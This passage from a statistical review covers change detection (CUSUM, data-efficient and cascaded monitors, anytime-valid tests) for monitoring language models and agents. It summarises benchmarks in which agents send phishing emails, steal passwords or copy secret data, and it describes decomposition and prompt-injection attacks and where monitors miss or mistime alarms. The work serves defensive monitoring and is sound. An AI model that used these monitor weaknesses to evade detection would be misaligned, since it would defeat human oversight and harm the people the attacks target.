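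The converse does not hold, because a monitor can have a long enough average run length and still be nearly certain to raise a false alarm in some stretch of tokens. For example, it might never raise an alarm in the first 12,000 tokens and then raise one almost immediately afterward. An operator who cares about false alarms per reply should therefore measure them per reply.

### Page's running sum

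The oldest method of change detection, Walter Shewhart's control chart, compares each new measurement with a fixed limit. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, it is simple but slow to detect small changes, because it ignores all earlier measurements. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up instead. Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates one number at each token:

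Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

Here ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of token t, comparing hallucinated with accurate text, and h is the threshold. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it. On average, accurate tokens lower S and hallucinated tokens raise it.

Suppose a reply turns false at token 5, and the threshold is 4.61.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
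|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Sum without resets | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

CUSUM crosses the threshold at token 9, four tokens after the onset. The mildly suspicious second token has no lasting effect, because the third brings the sum back to zero. Token 7 looks accurate, but it lowers the sum only slightly.

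Without resets, the sum has reached only 2.9 by token 9, because the hallucinated tokens must first cancel the negative total from the accurate opening. After several hundred accurate tokens, that total would be far more negative. Wald's test avoids this by stopping and judging the text accurate when the sum falls to a lower limit, whereas CUSUM continues until it raises an alarm.

The example's threshold, h = ln 100 ≈ 4.61, guarantees an average run length of at least 100 tokens if the likelihood ratios are correct. On accurate text, a sum of log-likelihood ratios starting at a given token has a probability of at most e^(−h), or one in 100, of ever reaching h. CUSUM in effect starts a new sum at every token and raises an alarm when any of them reaches h, so a false alarm takes at least 100 tokens on average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on the statistician Gary Lorden, describes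 how he used such one-sided tests to analyse CUSUM in 1971.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden also proved a lower bound on the delay:

expected delay ≥ ln(average run length) / D

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two feature distributions, is the average evidence in nats that each hallucinated token provides. To keep false alarms as rare as the run length requires, a detector must collect about ln(run length) nats before it raises an alarm, which takes about ln(run length)/D tokens.

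The bound applies to the worst case, in which both the position of the onset and the tokens before it are as unfavourable as possible. CUSUM's worst case is a hallucination that begins when the sum is at zero, its lowest possible value. Lorden showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the bound as the run length grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, at any run length, no method has a shorter worst-case delay.

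To calculate the bound for hallucinations, Itkin compared 33 features of accurate and hallucinated tokens. Treating each feature as an independent bell curve gave a D of about 3.5 nats. With a run length of 100, the shortest possible delay is then:

ln(100) / 3.5 = 4.61 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

An estimate that did not assume normal distributions gave 2.8 nats and a delay of 1.6 tokens. Even the much stricter run length of 11,881 would raise the delay only from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens.

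The figure of 1.3 tokens is approximate because this simple form of the bound becomes exact only for very long run lengths. The bound also treats tokens as independent, but several of the features cover a window of text, so neighbouring tokens share some evidence. Itkin therefore considers 1.3 tokens optimistic, which would put the detectors closer to the true limit than they appear.

### How fast the detectors were

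Itkin tested the detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of language-model replies in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 replies, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination. The detectors use 33 features per token, drawn from statistics of the text, entailment scores (another model's estimates of whether one text follows from another) and the log-probabilities that the generating model gave its tokens. None of the features is a raw activation. The statistics of adding up evidence would be the same for a probe that reads activations, but the amount of evidence per token could be quite different.

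The simplest detector was a logistic regression, which scores each token separately, like a linear probe. The second used boosted decision trees, which also score tokens separately but can combine features nonlinearly. The third was a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary of the reply at every token. Itkin tried it both with a plain threshold on its output and with CUSUM. A fourth detector used CUSUM with likelihood ratios calculated from normal distributions fitted to the features.

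| Detector, run length 100 | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with fitted bell curves | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Logistic regression | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, plain threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The bell-curve CUSUM was the slowest, although it follows the optimal procedure most closely. CUSUM's optimality depends on accurate likelihood ratios, and these were wrong because bell curves describe the features poorly. Adding features made the detector worse.

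Each delay in the table covers only the hallucinations that detector caught. The recurrent network with CUSUM was faster than the boosted trees but caught far fewer onsets, and those may have been the easier ones. To include the misses, Itkin also averaged the delay over all 943 replies, counting each miss as the number of tokens from the onset to the end of the reply. This average was between 56 and 66 tokens. If a detector catches 30% of onsets after 12 tokens, for example, and the missed replies run on for another 75 tokens on average, the overall delay is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 75, or about 56 tokens. Nearly all of that delay comes from the misses, so catching the same 30% sooner would barely reduce it.

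### Why most onsets go uncaught

Part of the reason is that individual tokens provide weak evidence. Itkin cites a 2025 study by Snel and colleagues, which found that the first token of a hallucination can be distinguished from accurate text with an AUROC of about 0.8, while the tokens after it score near 0.5, no better than chance. A detector that misses the first token may have little evidence left to accumulate.

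The share is also lower because Itkin counts a reply as a miss when the alarm comes before the onset, even if the monitor would have reacted to the hallucination itself. With a run length of 100 and an onset at token 60, the chance that a false alarm has already occurred is about 45% if false alarms are independent.

Early alarms seem to account for many of the misses by the recurrent network with CUSUM. It caught 19% of onsets at a run length of 50, 24% at 100 and 32% at 200. A longer run length requires a higher threshold, which cannot make a detector react to a hallucination that a lower threshold would miss, so the increase must come from fewer early alarms. The logistic regression instead fell from 35% to 20%, which indicates that it was failing to react at all. An operator would want to know the two kinds of miss separately, because early alarms call for a higher threshold and failures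 to react call for a lower one.

### Better scores or better accumulation

Replacing the logistic regression with the recurrent network and CUSUM reduced the delay by 19.3 tokens. Itkin divided this reduction into three steps. Replacing the logistic regression with boosted trees saved 12.9 tokens, adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5, and replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved the last 1.9, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. So two thirds of the improvement came from scoring individual tokens better, and about a quarter came from adding up the scores.

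A variant of Lorden's formula shows how much of the available evidence a score uses. For scores that are not true log-likelihood ratios, the delay of CUSUM is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I, where I = ω × (mean score on hallucinated tokens)

The constant ω converts the score into nats. It is the positive number for which e^(ω × score) averages 1 on accurate tokens, and it equals 1 for a true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin proves that I cannot exceed D, the evidence in the features. For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and the mean score on hallucinated tokens was 0.82, so I = 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78 nats per token. D was about 3.5 nats per token, or 4.5 times as much.

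Nearly all of this loss occurs when the network reduces the features to a single score, which loses a factor of about 4. Adding up the scores with CUSUM loses a factor of only about 1.1. If the scores are independent, as the formula assumes, even a perfect way of accumulating the same scores would therefore recover little of this loss.

At 0.78 nats per token, the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the 11.5 that Itkin observed. The prediction is probably too short because the network's scores change slowly, with a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The standard correction for correlated scores predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it describes detectors that take much longer to decide than these did.

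Itkin tried several ways of getting more from the score. Multiplying every score by a constant cannot help, because it changes the signal and the noise equally. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, then

I ≈ 2(m/σ)²

where m is half the gap between the average scores on hallucinated and accurate tokens, and σ is the standard deviation on accurate ones. Doubling every score doubles both m and σ. To halve the delay, m/σ would have to rise by about 41%. Correcting the network's probabilities with a more flexible curve raised I by only 12%, and training the network to produce steadier scores on accurate text reduced m along with σ.

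Adding evidence to the features didn't help either. Itkin had the generating model answer the same prompt five more times and measured how far the new answers contradicted the original. This raised D by about 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster and no more accurate. A larger D lowers the theoretical limit, but a trained detector may not get any closer to it.

One explanation is that the detectors make poor use of much of the 3.5 nats. Hallucinated tokens differ from accurate ones mainly in how widely their features vary, and the difference in the features' averages is worth only 0.40 nats. Suppose a feature stays between −1 and 1 in accurate text and swings between −3 and 3 in hallucinated text, with a mean of zero in both. A linear score of that feature has the same average before and after the onset, so CUSUM accumulates no evidence of the change. Squaring the feature would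 reveal it. Itkin found that a CUSUM built on such differences caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best detector that scored tokens separately, though only on replies from open models. The second-degree terms of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe could respond to the same kind of difference in activations.

Itkin suggests looking for features whose averages change when a hallucination starts and names the model's internal states as a candidate. The experiments did not test internal states.

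### Running sums and moving averages

The probes that Anthropic and Google tested combine token scores with an exponential moving average instead of CUSUM. Page proposed averages of past measurements as well as cumulative sums. Applied to log-likelihood ratios, the moving average is:

Zₜ = λℓₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' first probes used λ = ½.

CUSUM and the moving average can rank the same two replies in opposite orders. Suppose one reply contains a single token with a log-likelihood ratio of 3, another contains 20 tokens in a row at 0.3, and every other token in both replies is at zero. CUSUM reaches 3 on the first reply and 6 on the second. With λ = ½, the moving average reaches 1.5 on the first and never exceeds 0.3 on the second. CUSUM is much better at detecting weak evidence that persists. A smaller λ would narrow the difference by averaging over more tokens,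 but the average would then rise more slowly after a sudden change.

The moving average tolerates badly calibrated scores better than CUSUM does. If a probe's scores are slightly too high, so that accurate tokens average +0.05 instead of a negative number, CUSUM drifts upwards and crosses a threshold of 4.61 about every 92 tokens, even without noise. The moving average settles around 0.05. Xie and colleagues say an advantage of the moving average is that it can work without knowledge of the distributions before and after the change.

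Itkin dealt with this problem by subtracting a constant from every score. The constant is halfway between the average scores for accurate and hallucinated tokens. If a detector's log-odds averaged −4 on accurate tokens and −2 on hallucinated ones, CUSUM would almost never rise above zero without this correction. Subtracting −3 would change the averages to −1 and +1. A model update that shifts all the scores could undo the correction, so an operator would have to recalculate the constant along with the threshold.

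The choice of method also depends on how long the problem lasts. CUSUM's optimality assumes a permanent change. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (2017), a study of faulty satellite-navigation signals by Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, reports that comparing each measurement separately with a threshold is optimal for a change that lasts only one measurement. Egea-Roca and colleagues knew of no optimal method for changes of intermediate length and proposed summing only the most recent measurements, over a window as long as the change. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) describes results in which this method and a CUSUM restricted to the same window perform equally well when false alarms are very rare.

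Hallucinations in RAGTruth are short, with an average length of about 11 tokens, since a hallucinated token is followed by another 90.7% of the time. At that rate, about two thirds of hallucinations end within 11 tokens, which is roughly how long the fastest detector took to raise an alarm.

Short passages also limit how rare false alarms can be. At 0.78 nats per token, an average passage provides about 8.6 nats of evidence, enough for a run length of about 5,000 tokens between false alarms. Longer run lengths need more evidence than the average passage contains, however well the monitor accumulates it. A reply that explains how to build a weapon may continue for hundreds of tokens, which is much closer to CUSUM's assumption that a change persists once it starts. With the same evidence per token, a run length of 100 million tokens would require 18.4 nats and a delay of about 24 tokens.

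Sokolov and colleagues argue that average delay is the wrong target for threats that must be caught before a deadline, because a late alarm is as useless as none. They propose maximising the probability of detection within a fixed window while limiting the probability of a false alarm in any window. This would suit a monitor that has to stop a reply before it reaches the crucial step of a dangerous procedure.

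### Alarms before the failure begins

Even an immediate alarm comes after the first bad token, so a monitor must respond to earlier signs to prevent a failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tests whether linear probes on activations can detect such signs before repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it runs out of tokens.

The researchers had three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each write ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the loops and marked where they began, and human reviewers checked these labels in the test data. Between 3% and 9% of the replies in the main test set ended in a loop. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy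 replies in the calibration data raised an alarm, and repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

| Guarded model | First alarm before the loop, 5% limit | Median first alarm, 5% limit | First alarm before the loop, 1% limit | Median first alarm, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 172 tokens before | 43% | 38 tokens after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 137 tokens before | 18% | 250 tokens after |
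| Mistral-7B | 26% | 108 tokens after | 8% | 300 tokens after |

The percentages cover only the looping replies on which the probe raised an alarm, but at the 5% limit that was nearly all of them. Some of the early alarms are luck, since alarms at random positions, with the same 5% limit, came before the loop in 17% to 34% of the looping replies they flagged. The probes on Apertus and Llama did much better than random alarms, but at the 1% limit the typical alarm came after the loop had begun on all three models. On programming and medical prompts, which were kept out of training, the share of early alarms at the 5% limit fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

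Ordinary performance measures don't show these differences. All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99 for telling looping replies from healthy ones, but so did a rule that raised an alarm only when a reply reached the token limit, by which time the loop had used all the remaining tokens. Among 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus, AUROC poorly predicted which probes flagged the most tokens just before the onset.

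De Negri and colleagues count an alarm before the onset as a success if the reply later fails, whereas Itkin counts it as a miss. By Itkin's rule, two thirds of the alarms on Apertus would be misses. De Negri and colleagues' rule makes more sense if early alarms respond to real signs of trouble, but some may only reflect the length of the reply. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began later in the reply than the point where most healthy replies ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by giving later tokens higher scores. De Negri and colleagues also placed the onset at the first token of the pattern, before any repetition is visible, and a later onset would make every alarm look earlier.

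They also trained small adjustments to the layers beneath each probe. In the 256 tokens before the onset, these adapted probes flagged about three to six times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. The first alarm came before the loop only slightly more often (in 70% of cases on Apertus, 66% on Llama and 31% on Mistral), because most of the extra flags fell in replies that already had an early alarm. An adapted probe also takes far more compute to run, because it needs a second pass through the adjusted layers.

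Another common way to accumulate evidence is to require several flagged tokens in a row. This suppresses isolated false alarms, so the operator can lower the threshold without exceeding the 5% limit. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 tokens, resetting the threshold each time. With a run of 64, the adapted probe on Apertus flagged 71% of the 256 tokens before the onset, up from 52%. But the first alarm came later, because it could be raised only once the run was complete. The median warning on Apertus shrank from 214 tokens to 177, and on Mistral the ordinary probe's median alarm moved from 108 tokens after the onset to 114.

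## Choosing when to run the expensive monitor

Itkin's detectors scored every token. A probe takes little enough compute to do this, but a second language model takes too much. The operator can use CUSUM's running sum to decide when to run the second model, because the sum measures how suspicious the recent text is. While the sum is low, running the second model is unlikely to lead to an alarm, so the operator can skip it.

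Statisticians developed this idea for battery-powered sensors. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) gives the example of sensors left for months in the habitat of seabirds that avoid people. The sensors save power by switching off most of the time, and can switch on other sensors that use more power when they detect something. Ideally, a detector takes few observations before a change occurs and skips few after it.

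Their first method requires an estimate of how likely the change is to occur at each step. The detector uses this estimate and the observations to compute the probability that the change has already happened. It raises an alarm when the probability passes an upper threshold, and skips observations while it is below a lower one. In simulations, this removed up to 70% of the observations before the change and kept the average delay within 10% of the delay with no skipping. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a more cautious figure of over 50% in their review.

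### Skipping observations

An operator rarely knows how likely a conversation is to turn harmful at a given token. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, removed the need for this estimate by modifying CUSUM. Their data-efficient CUSUM updates its sum W in one of two ways:

if Wₜ₋₁ ≥ 0, take observation t: Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ, −m)
if Wₜ₋₁ < 0, skip observation t: Wₜ = min(Wₜ₋₁ + μ, 0)

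As in ordinary CUSUM, the sum starts at zero, ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of observation t, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. When the sum is negative, the detector skips observations and adds a small constant μ for each one until the sum is back at zero, whereas ordinary CUSUM resets it to zero at once. The constant m limits how far the sum can fall, and therefore how many observations in a row the detector can skip.

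Suppose μ is 0.1 and the sum is 0.4. If the next log-likelihood ratio is −0.9, the sum falls to −0.5 and the detector skips five observations. If it is −1.4, the sum falls to −1.0 and the detector skips ten. The detector therefore skips more observations when the evidence that all is normal is stronger. With m = 0.5, it would skip five in both cases.

The operator uses μ to control the share of observations taken before the change. Let D₀ be the average amount by which a normal observation lowers the sum. If there is no limit on how far the sum can fall, the decreases from observations and the increases from skips must balance over a long run, so

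share of observations taken ≈ μ / (μ + D₀)

An operator who wants to take at most 5% of observations would set μ to about D₀/19. In one simulation, the formula predicted that the detector would take 26% of observations. It took 24.8% with a high alarm threshold but only 16% with a very low one, so the formula is most accurate when false alarms are rare.

Skipping does not cause extra false alarms. On the same data, W is never higher than the ordinary CUSUM sum, so a threshold of ln(average run length) still guarantees the required run length. A detector that takes a quarter of the observations raises only about a quarter as many false alarms at the same high threshold. The operator can therefore lower the threshold by about ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to remove some of the delay that skipping adds.

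The main theorem is that, for any fixed limit on the share of observations taken before the change, the average delay exceeds that of ordinary CUSUM by at most a constant that does not depend on the threshold. As the operator makes false alarms rarer, both delays grow and the constant becomes a smaller share of them, so the data-efficient detector approaches Lorden's lower bound, as CUSUM does. After the change, the sum tends to rise and seldom falls below zero, so the detector rarely skips observations, whereas one that skips at random keeps doing so.

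In simulations where the mean of a normal distribution rose by 0.75 standard deviations, taking half the observations with data-efficient CUSUM added only a small delay. Taking a quarter added a delay of about six observations. Skipping half the observations at random did considerably worse than data-efficient CUSUM.

The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and another afterwards, and that the operator knows both distributions. For Lorden's worst-case delay, it also requires a finite m, because otherwise a change could begin just after an extreme observation had started an arbitrarily long break.

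A monitor can go back and process text it skipped, which it can't do with a sensor's signal. If it couldn't go back, a ten-token gap in monitoring could cover most of a typical hallucination in RAGTruth.

### Switching between a probe and a language model

A probe can check the tokens that the expensive monitor skips, so no token has to go unmonitored. In *Quickest Change Detection With Observation Scheduling*, Ren, Johansson and Shi (2017) studied a detector that chooses at each moment between two kinds of observation that differ in quality and cost. In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) developed a version that can limit the expensive kind to any chosen share of the observations made before the change.

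Their detector starts with expensive observations and switches to inexpensive ones when the sum falls below zero. It switches back when the sum returns to zero or after a set number of inexpensive observations. They proved, again assuming independence, that its worst-case delay exceeds that of a detector using only expensive observations by a constant. In simulations, their detector was faster than one that chose between the two kinds at random in the same proportions.

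A probe and a language model could share the work in a similar way. The following example is hypothetical and uses round numbers. Suppose a probe yields 0.1 nats of evidence per harmful token on average, and a language model that reads the text, or "reader", yields 0.5. The operator accepts one false alarm per million harmless tokens, so the alarm threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Dividing the threshold by the evidence per token gives the approximate delay:

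probe alone: 13.8 / 0.1 = 138 tokens
reader on every token: 13.8 / 0.5 ≈ 28 tokens

Now suppose the probe scores each token while the CUSUM sum is below 3 nats, and the reader takes over whenever the sum is at 3 or more. The probe needs 30 harmful tokens to bring the sum to 3, and the reader supplies the other 10.8 nats:

3 / 0.1 + 10.8 / 0.5 = 30 + 21.6 ≈ 52 tokens

The probe's sum alone gives a rough upper limit on how often the reader runs on harmless text. At any given harmless token, the chance that a CUSUM sum is 3 or above is at most about e^(−3), or 5%. The true share should be lower, because the reader's stronger evidence brings the sum of a harmless text back below 3 more quickly. If both scores follow bell curves, the reader runs on only about 1% of harmless tokens. But 5% is a safer figure for planning, since real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves so closely.

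| Reader switches on at | Approximate delay | Harmless tokens read, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats (always on) | 28 tokens | 100% |
| 1 nat | 36 tokens | 37% |
| 3 nats | 52 tokens | 5% |
| 4.6 nats | 64 tokens | 1% |
| 6.9 nats | 83 tokens | 0.1% |
| Never | 138 tokens | 0% |

As the switching level rises, the delay grows in proportion and the reader's share of tokens falls exponentially, so cutting that share tenfold adds only about 18 tokens of delay. If the reader ran on a random 5% of tokens instead, the evidence would average 0.12 nats per token and the delay would be about 115 tokens rather than 52.

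With a switching level of 3, the combination is about 24 tokens slower than the constant reader, however rare false alarms must be. At one false alarm per billion tokens, the delay would be 65 tokens for the combination and 41 for the constant reader. The extra delay is also constant in the theorems. These figures leave out random variation, which can push the sum back below 3 after the harm has begun and switch the reader off for a while.

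### When both monitors make the same mistake

The threshold of 13.8 nats limits false alarms to one per million tokens only if, at every harmless token, the likelihood ratio added to the sum averages no more than 1, given everything that came before. The reader's scores can break this condition if the reader and the probe make related errors, because the only harmless text the reader runs on is text the probe has already wrongly flagged.

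In a harmless recipe for bath bombs, the word "bomb" may raise the probe's sum to 3 and switch on the reader. If the reader's errors are independent of the probe's, the reader's scores average −0.5 nats per token in this example, and the sum soon falls. But if the same word also causes the reader to err, its scores might average +0.2 nats per token. The sum would climb from 3 to 13.8 in about 54 tokens and raise a false alarm. False alarms would happen as often as these shared errors, whatever run length the operator had planned for.

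One remedy is to estimate the reader's log-likelihood ratios only from texts on which the probe's sum has already reached 3. Viola and Jones applied the same principle to the later stages of their face detector.

Another option is to discard the probe's evidence when the reader takes over. Lubenia and Banerjee's detector resets its sum to zero before each return to expensive observations. In the example, the reader would then have to supply all 13.8 nats, which increases the delay from 52 to about 58 tokens. The reset prevents the monitor from counting one alarming phrase twice, but it can't correct the reader's own errors on that phrase, and it doesn't account for correlation between neighbouring tokens.

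### The cost of rereading a conversation

The example also assumes that the reader uses the same amount of compute for every token it scores. In practice, a language model needs the earlier text as context, so it must process any text it skipped before it can score a new token. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost* (2019) treats the related problem of a detector that is penalized for each switch.

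Many monitors for agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) go further and reread the whole conversation at every check. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written per sample

The two token counts are totals over all checks. One transcript in the benchmark has 72 messages, in which an agent sends phishing emails, collects passwords and mails them to the attacker. If all the messages were equally long, a monitor that read each message once would process 72 message lengths, while one that reread the whole conversation so far after each message would process 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628, or 36.5 times as many. With rereading, the total grows quadratically, so the monitor processes about four times as many tokens for a conversation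 twice as long.

Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice, because monitors check only some messages and message lengths vary. But other choices increase the compute needed. Most of their monitors averaged five samples for each score, and step-by-step reasoning makes a monitor's output 10 to 100 times longer.

Checking less often reduces the amount of text a monitor rereads, but the total still grows quadratically with the number of messages. Once a conversation exceeds about 40 messages, a monitor that rereads everything at 5% of them, evenly spaced, processes more text than one that reads each message once. A running sum that triggers such a monitor therefore saves less computation in a long conversation than one would expect from the share of messages checked.

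The added context improves detection. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, a document or tool output contains hidden instructions for the agent. Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B as the monitor to judge the agent's actions, and allowed it to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Giving the monitor the whole conversation instead of only the current message raised its detection rate from 78% to 94% for decomposition attacks and from 82% to 99.7% for injections.

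Alarms were often badly timed, however. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. When given the whole conversation, the monitor raised a timely alarm in only 43% of decomposition attacks, mostly because its alarms came too early. That figure is optimistic because they chose the threshold on the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered such figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

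A monitor can avoid rereading earlier text by storing its computations on it, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, but this takes more memory. It can also read only the latest part of the conversation. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated coding agents that at some point begin an unauthorised action, such as copying secret data. Of the attacks the monitor caught, it flagged 59% within three steps of the first unauthorised step when it had the five preceding steps as context, compared with 55% when it had the full history and 52% when it had no history.

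If the monitor reads a fixed number of steps at a time, the compute it uses grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. But the runs had at most 20 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks. In the phishing transcript, 42 messages separate the agent's decision to send the emails from its decision to mail out the passwords, and a monitor that read only a short window would miss the connection.

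### Simple rules as the first stage

Felicia and colleagues also tested a cascade that reduces the number of steps a language model must check. Its first stage gives each step a confidence score using 847 text patterns associated with security problems, which take almost no compute to apply. The cascade clears steps that score 0.40 or less, raises an alarm for those that score 0.80 or more, and sends the rest to GPT-4.1-mini.

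The rules settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost per 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. The saving hardly depended on how common attacks were. When the share of runs containing an attack rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Accuracy suffered badly, though, in a test on 108 runs with an attack and 108 without:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Caught attacks with a timely alarm |
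|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

An alarm counts as timely here if it comes at the first unauthorised step or within the next three. The rules did no better on timing than alarms raised at random steps. On average, the rules raised the alarm five steps too early because their patterns also matched ordinary code.

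The cascade flagged eight times as many harmless runs as the language model alone, because the rules could raise alarms that the language model never checked. If the cascade had raised an alarm only when the language model also flagged the step, it could have flagged no more than 5.6% of harmless runs, assuming the model gave the same verdict on each step as it did alone. This would have saved less, because the high-scoring steps would also have gone to the language model, and it would not have helped with attacks on steps that the rules wrongly cleared.

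The false positive rates depend heavily on the test data. On a larger collection built from the same templates as the development data, the rules flagged only 18.6% of harmless runs and the language model 36.4%. The compute figures are therefore more reliable than the exact figures for lost accuracy.

### A running sum with no formal guarantee

StepShield's rules judge each step separately. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) instead accumulated evidence over time to decide when to use extra computation. They wanted to stop a small model (1.5 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each) from getting stuck while solving mathematics problems.

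Their controller examines the model's output in windows of 64 tokens, starting a new window every 32 tokens. It scores each window for signs of trouble, such as repeated phrases and changes in the model's uncertainty, and compares the score with those of reference windows at a similar position in other answers. The result is q, roughly the share of reference windows that look at least as bad. A formula turns q into a factor e, and the controller updates its sum:

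Sⱼ = max(0, Sⱼ₋₁) + ln eⱼ

A window that looks worse than 99% of the reference windows adds about 1.7 to the sum, while a typical window subtracts about 0.6. When the sum reaches a threshold, the controller deletes the latest part of the answer and has the model write it again under tighter restrictions on repetition.

The sum has the same form as CUSUM but lacks its false-alarm guarantee, which would require the factor e to average at most 1 on healthy text, given all the earlier windows. Ettifouri and colleagues could not prove this, because neighbouring windows share half their tokens and the text itself is statistically dependent. They therefore claim no guarantee and set the threshold by experiment. On the MATH-500 problem set, they chose a threshold of 11.4, at which 3 of 62 healthy answers (4.8%) triggered an alarm.

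These figures show roughly how much the dependence matters. If the factors met the condition, a threshold of 11.4 would limit false alarms to about 0.15% of answers of typical length, roughly a thirtieth of the observed rate. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, the threshold had to be raised to 47.7, a level that a sum meeting the condition would practically never reach, and 14 of 299 answers still exceeded it.

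On MATH-500, the controller raised the share of correct answers from 54.7% to 56.4% and used 5.1% more tokens. Rewriting at random points gave 54.6%, although this control intervened in fewer than half as many answers as the controller did. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was 16.6% with the controller and 16.7% without it, and the controller used 2.1% more tokens. In a smaller test on MATH-500, a version that never reset its sum solved the same number of problems as the full controller with fewer tokens, so the experiments do not show that the CUSUM reset helped.

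## Anytime-valid tests against a single calibrated threshold

Two other kinds of monitor come with a proven limit on false alarms, which Ettifouri and colleagues' controller lacks. An anytime-valid test tracks a measure of evidence that an operator can check after every step without raising the false-alarm probability above a chosen limit. A calibrated threshold is applied to the raw score, and the operator sets it using whole runs instead of single steps. Both limit the chance that a harmless run ever triggers an alarm, whereas CUSUM's average run length describes the time between false alarms.

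### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Each extra check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, just as each extra token does for a probe that takes a maximum over tokens. If a monitor flags 5% of successful runs at each step and its errors are independent across steps, it flags 64% of them at least once in 20 steps. Errors at neighbouring steps often coincide, so the real figure is lower, but the single-step rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

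Even when a verifier's probabilities are accurate, a threshold on them can flag far more successful runs than intended, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example. A verifier is a model that scores an agent's progress after each step, often as a probability of success. Suppose one correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% probability of success and the rest a 50% probability. An operator flags every run below 1%, hoping to flag at most 1% of the successful ones. Of 100,000 runs, 495 in the low-scoring group and 500 in the other group succeed, so the rule flags 495 of 995 successful runs, or about half. The threshold keeps the success rate among flagged runs below 1%, but it doesn't limit how many of the successful runs get flagged.

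### A ratio with a guarantee at every step

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues propose, turns the scores of any verifier into an alarm rule. It compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one:

Mₜ = p_failed(s₁, …, sₜ) / p_successful(s₁, …, sₜ)

M starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm on a successful run. The logarithm of M is the total from Wald's test, computed for the whole sequence, so the scores do not have to be independent.

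Suppose the verifier marks each step as good or bad, and that it marks 50% of steps bad in failed runs and 20% in successful runs, regardless of what came before. A bad mark multiplies M by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a good mark multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the marks are bad, bad, good, bad, bad, M takes the values 2.5, 6.25, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4, and the test raises an alarm at the fifth step.

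The proof of the guarantee starts from what happens in a successful run. In the example, the next factor averages 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The same is true in general:

average of Mₜ given the past
= Mₜ₋₁ × Σ p_successful(s | past) × p_failed(s | past) / p_successful(s | past)
= Mₜ₋₁ × Σ p_failed(s | past)
= Mₜ₋₁

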